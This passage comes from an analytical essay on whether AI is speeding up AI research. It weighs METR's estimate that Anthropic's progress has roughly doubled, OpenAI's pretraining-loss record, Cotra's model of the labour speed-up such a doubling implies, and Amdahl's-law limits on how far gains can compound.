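| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are especially rough, because they assume the curve holds for tasks much shorter than those measured. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Assuming a 40-hour working week, METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 18 times the implied horizon at OpenAI.

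*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap at an 80% success rate. Naam, a technology writer, converted Epoch AI's capability index into METR-style horizons. The best models in September had a horizon of 26.7 hours by this method, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times the one Google had published for its own work. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

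Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks selecting for neat tasks, which have a clear goal and can be scored automatically. A request at work may depend on an undocumented decision or on code that another team is changing. This explanation is plausible, though other factors also affect the size of the gap. It is also a reason to doubt that gains on verifiable tasks carry over to other work.

The ratios were much smaller, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, when Naam used the index scores of the same models that the companies had measured instead of the best available. Critics also question whether the index is the right measure to convert. If *k* is 1, a 50% horizon of one working week corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 10 hours, well short of 26.7 hours.

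Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible. Suppose 15% of requests would fail whatever the agent did, because the data is missing or the idea cannot work. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With *k* at 1, this cuts a 10-hour horizon at 80% success to 2.5 hours, while a 50% horizon falls only from 40 hours to 28. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%. Impossible tasks could therefore explain why OpenAI's implied 80% horizon hardly grew. They cannot explain the whole gap, however. For a model with a 40-hour horizon to succeed on only 46% of requests that take two to four hours, about half of those requests would have to be impossible.

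The scoring method may matter more. OpenAI's November figures count a task as unsuccessful if a person stepped in, even if the agent then finished it. If half of all successes involved some help, as in the September figures for longer tasks, then 35% unaided success would mean about 70% success overall. That would close much of the gap between 35% and the roughly 88% of such tasks that a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete. But the two reports used different methods, and some interventions must have rescued tasks that the agent would have failed.

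How benchmarks time people may also explain some of the gap. People who do benchmark tasks are often new to the code, and may need several hours for work that the code's usual developer could do in one. The same work then counts as a longer task on a benchmark than it would inside a company.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam's comparison can't settle this because it includes no internal figures from Anthropic, which has not published comparable ones.

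Part of the gap may also close with time. An eighteen-fold increase is a little over four doublings, so OpenAI's agents would complete half of week-long tasks unaided in about 15 months if their horizon grew at METR's rate, and in about 21 months at the slower rate implied by OpenAI's own figures. That would be between January and July 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but such a system would also have to recover from a failed research plan, which the shadow agents could not do.

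## What the pace of AI development shows

If AI is helping companies build better AI, their models should be improving faster than they used to. Outsiders can check this without knowing which tasks AI agents did. But a faster pace could come from agents speeding up engineering alone. A team whose agents set up an experiment in an hour instead of two days will get results sooner, even if people still choose every experiment.

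### METR's estimate for Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

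The main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

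The public models' scores alone could also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out. A jump could still explain part of the rise. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line, and got a pace 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times when allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled.

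Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. All these figures come from one company's models and records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They are still higher than some experts expected. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

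AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly". METR's finding is narrower because the index is built from tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, therefore doubts how far the finding applies to complex work. Scores on tasks with clear answers could rise twice as fast while the models got better at choosing experiments only slowly or not at all.

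METR's findings about the work itself suggest that engineering has become faster. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right about the pace, a company can roughly double its pace of AI development while people still supply most of the judgement.

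### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and dprkay notes that another favoured a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

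Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The staff also say that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter. METR depends on companies for access, which gave it a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, but it criticised the redactions openly and took no payment.

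nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a LessWrong thread. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on the public capability index in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Nobody attributes OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Large-scale reinforcement learning may therefore have caused the same speed-up at Anthropic, only later.

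Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, which fits the first half of this account. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, so a lasting change at Anthropic is not enough to show that AI doing research caused it. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors mattered in late 2025, but it thinks AI has since become the main cause. Its reasons for thinking so are redacted.

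The answer affects Anthropic's safety commitments. The company's policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

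### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up in labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Her calculation starts from effective compute, which combines the computing power a company uses in training with the savings from better methods:

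effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

Because the two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. Suppose effective compute used to grow by two units a year, one from larger training runs and one from better methods. Doubling that pace means growing by four units a year. If training runs still supply one, methods must supply three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods had supplied two-thirds of the old growth, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

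Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model:

pace of improvement in methods = (labour)^½ × (experiment compute)^½

With the same experiment compute, doubling the pace at which methods improve takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times the labour.

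The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find, since a company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. For example, if each halving of the computing needed took 1.4 times as much labour as the one before, then after two extra halvings the company would need about twice the labour just to keep up its new pace. Cotra concludes that the speed-up today may need to be about 10 times, meaning that each researcher does everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

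The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies Cotra's method to METR's range, on the assumption that better methods previously supplied half of the growth. It does not yet account for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of improvement in methods | Labour speed-up needed | Labour speed-up if AI caused 80% of the extra progress |
|---|---|---|---|
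| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 17.6 |

METR's figure of 1.4, which covers models from all developers, implies a labour speed-up about a third as large as its headline figure does. The required speed-up also depends on how much past growth came from better methods. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. If they accounted for four-fifths of it, doubling the overall pace would require a labour speed-up of about fivefold instead of ninefold.

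Equal weights for labour and computing are only a convenient guess. To improve methods 2.5 times as fast, researchers would have to work 3.7 times as fast if labour had a weight of 0.7, and 21 times as fast if it had a weight of 0.3. AI may also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips by making training code faster. If it doubled the number of experiments, researchers would have to work 3.1 times as fast under equal weights, instead of 6.3 times.

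Another check uses the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If we again assume that coding and other work matter equally, and that AI sped up only the coding, research output per person would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The true figure could be higher, because AI probably helped with the other work as well and was more capable by October. It could also be lower, because a line of code may now be worth less, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

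Cotra finds some support in informal polls, in which Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. In March, the median answer among 130 research staff was about 4 times, and Anthropic thought even that was somewhat high. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, warned that such surveys are weak evidence because of small samples, coarse questions and the way companies frame them. People can also be much faster at tasks they would not have bothered with before, and speeding up those tasks adds less to the company's progress. The closeness of 10 and 12 is therefore only weak confirmation.

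Cotra is right that labour has to speed up by more than overall progress does, as long as training runs and experiments don't speed up too. The figure of 10 is much less certain. So is her warning that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, because that would also require each gain to speed up the next one enough to overcome limited computing power and new ideas getting harder to find.

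### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss is a measure of progress from a second company and does not depend on how anyone combines benchmarks. Pachocki published results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same collection of OpenAI's own code, which was kept out of their training. The measure, *L*, is log-perplexity, which is like the bits per byte in Karpathy's autoresearch but uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens instead of bytes. Raschka (2026) illustrates it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and does the same for every token in the test.

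overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Converted back with e^(−*L*), these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record of loss, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take over three years at the old pace and about five months at the new one.

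*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, argues that the change could have happened without help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had much more computing power than it had used for earlier runs. The results of two years of human research and several larger training runs could therefore have appeared on the graph within a few months.

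A delay would make progress look too slow in the early years and too fast in 2026. Loss fell from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 over about three and a half years, which averages about 0.04 a year. That is twice the old rate in METR's fit and about a quarter of the new one. If the delay is the main explanation, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas if AI is driving the change, the fast pace should continue or increase.

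Raschka wishes OpenAI had published the computing power used for each model, which would help separate the effects of larger runs from those of better methods. Both explanations could be partly right. OpenAI's researchers credited Codex with helping generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, but most of the two-year backlog dates from before agents were good enough to do that.

The measurements could exaggerate the change. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), also by Mowshowitz, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new vocabulary it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new vocabulary splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 5%, or 0.045, which would hide two years of progress at the old rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact,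 though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test data. All of it was code, so adding more code to the training mix could lower the loss without making the model better at predicting other text.

### What loss leaves out

The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. During the same period, growth in the capability index sped up by 90%, one of the biggest changes of pace in the field, and loss alone would not have revealed it.

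That is the most relevant of Kaplan's objections to using loss as a measure. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits to loss and pass each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, and describing three drawbacks of such limits: loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, companies could easily game it, and a limit would encourage them to get their gains from reinforcement learning instead. Lorica also reports, from the same exchange, that companies could use the time spent waiting at a limit to find better ways to train.

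Gaming is less of a problem for a record of past models, because OpenAI built most of them before anyone proposed a limit. A more serious problem is that loss omits the effects of reinforcement learning, so the overall pace of development could be faster or slower than the pace measured by loss. The capability index covers the effects of both stages of training, but companies can tune their models to benchmarks, and many benchmarks are nearly saturated. Progress on both measures sped up in 2026, although at different companies, which makes a real acceleration more likely than a speedup on either measure alone would.

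Neither measure shows how good a model's research judgement is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, observed about Pachocki's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki thinks that AI, which has produced a rapid series of fundamental advances in mathematics, could do the same in pretraining as soon as 2027. Falling loss makes stronger models likely, but it does not show that they will be good at choosing experiments that take months to check.

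### Whether speeding up routine work is enough

Favaro and Clark's cautious argument was that gains compound even if AI never acquires good judgement. The argument assumes that choosing a direction is less than 10% of the work.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how far this can go. If a fraction *f* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up of the whole is

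speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days without AI, and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days and is about 5.3 times faster overall. More than half of that time is spent on the tenth of the work that AI did not speed up. The table gives the results for other shares.

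| Share of work sped up | Speed-up if that share runs 10 times faster | Speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

These gains are large and require no judgement from AI, but they can still fail to compound. Suppose the share stays at 90% and each new generation of models does its part twice as fast as the last. As *s* goes from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, the overall speedup rises from 5.3 times to 6.9, 8.2 and 9.0. Each doubling adds less to the speedup, and it never reaches 10. Lambert means something close to this when he says in Interconnects that friction will keep progress nearer to linear.

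Lambert applies the law to the people directing the agents. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but he doubts that many people could think of 300 to 400 useful tasks a day. He also expects competition for a company's computing power to keep causing delays, however good the models become.

Gains can keep compounding only if people do a shrinking share of the work. This can happen to some extent without AI gaining judgement, if one decision by a researcher starts to cover a hundred experiments instead of ten. It can also happen when AI takes over work that has become a bottleneck. Anthropic found that human code review slowed it down once agents wrote most of the code, and it now has Claude review every change first. In a test on past changes, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website.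 However, code review is easier to hand over than research direction, because bugs eventually cause failures that people notice.

Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. Choosing between them then becomes a larger part of the job. The single-digit share of time that Favaro and Clark mention comes from a period when everything else was slow, so it is weak evidence of what the share would be after a speed-up.

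By the same law, for researchers to work ten times faster overall, as Cotra's figure implies, the tasks AI doesn't speed up must have taken less than 10% of their time. If those tasks took 5%, everything else would have to run 19 times faster. So either judgement was a very small part of the work, as Favaro and Clark believe, or AI is already speeding up some of it, or the true figure is below ten. With a threefold labour speed-up, up to a third of the work could continue at its old pace.

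Waiting for experiments is another limit. If half of a project's time goes on training runs that nobody can shorten, people working ten times faster would make the project only 1.8 times faster. In Cotra's model, the speedup is √10, or about 3.2 times, because extra labour can make up for scarce computing. Researchers can do this by designing smaller tests or dropping weak ideas before running them. Both require some judgement, so how well AI can substitute for computing depends partly on whether it has that judgement, which is the ability in dispute.

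Favaro and Clark's case also depends on how much progress comes from rare, large ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, from an uncertain extrapolation, that the switch to Transformers alone supplied about 70% of the total saving in computing at 2023 budgets, counting each tenfold saving equally. Routine work can still be very productive between such ideas, and much of the Transformer's advantage appeared only because companies kept scaling it up. But if small improvements start to run out, faster routine work makes that happen sooner without producing the next large idea.

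METR's estimate fits the cautious half of Favaro and Clark's argument better than the claim that gains keep compounding. Anthropic seems to have sped up before AI could make major contributions alone, so AI can apparently raise the pace substantially by doing routine work. Lambert expected this too, writing in March that 2026 would "feel like a huge step" as companies applied AI to their whole workflow, and predicting that the gains would then meet friction.

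Part of their disagreement also comes from scale. dprkay points out that a straight line on the capability index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so the same progress could look linear on one graph and exponential on another. On the index, a one-time gain from faster engineering would bend the line once, leaving it straight but steeper, while a loop in which each model speeds up the next would make the line keep getting steeper. METR's graph covers only a year since the bend, with few models and wide margins of error, so either shape would fit it.
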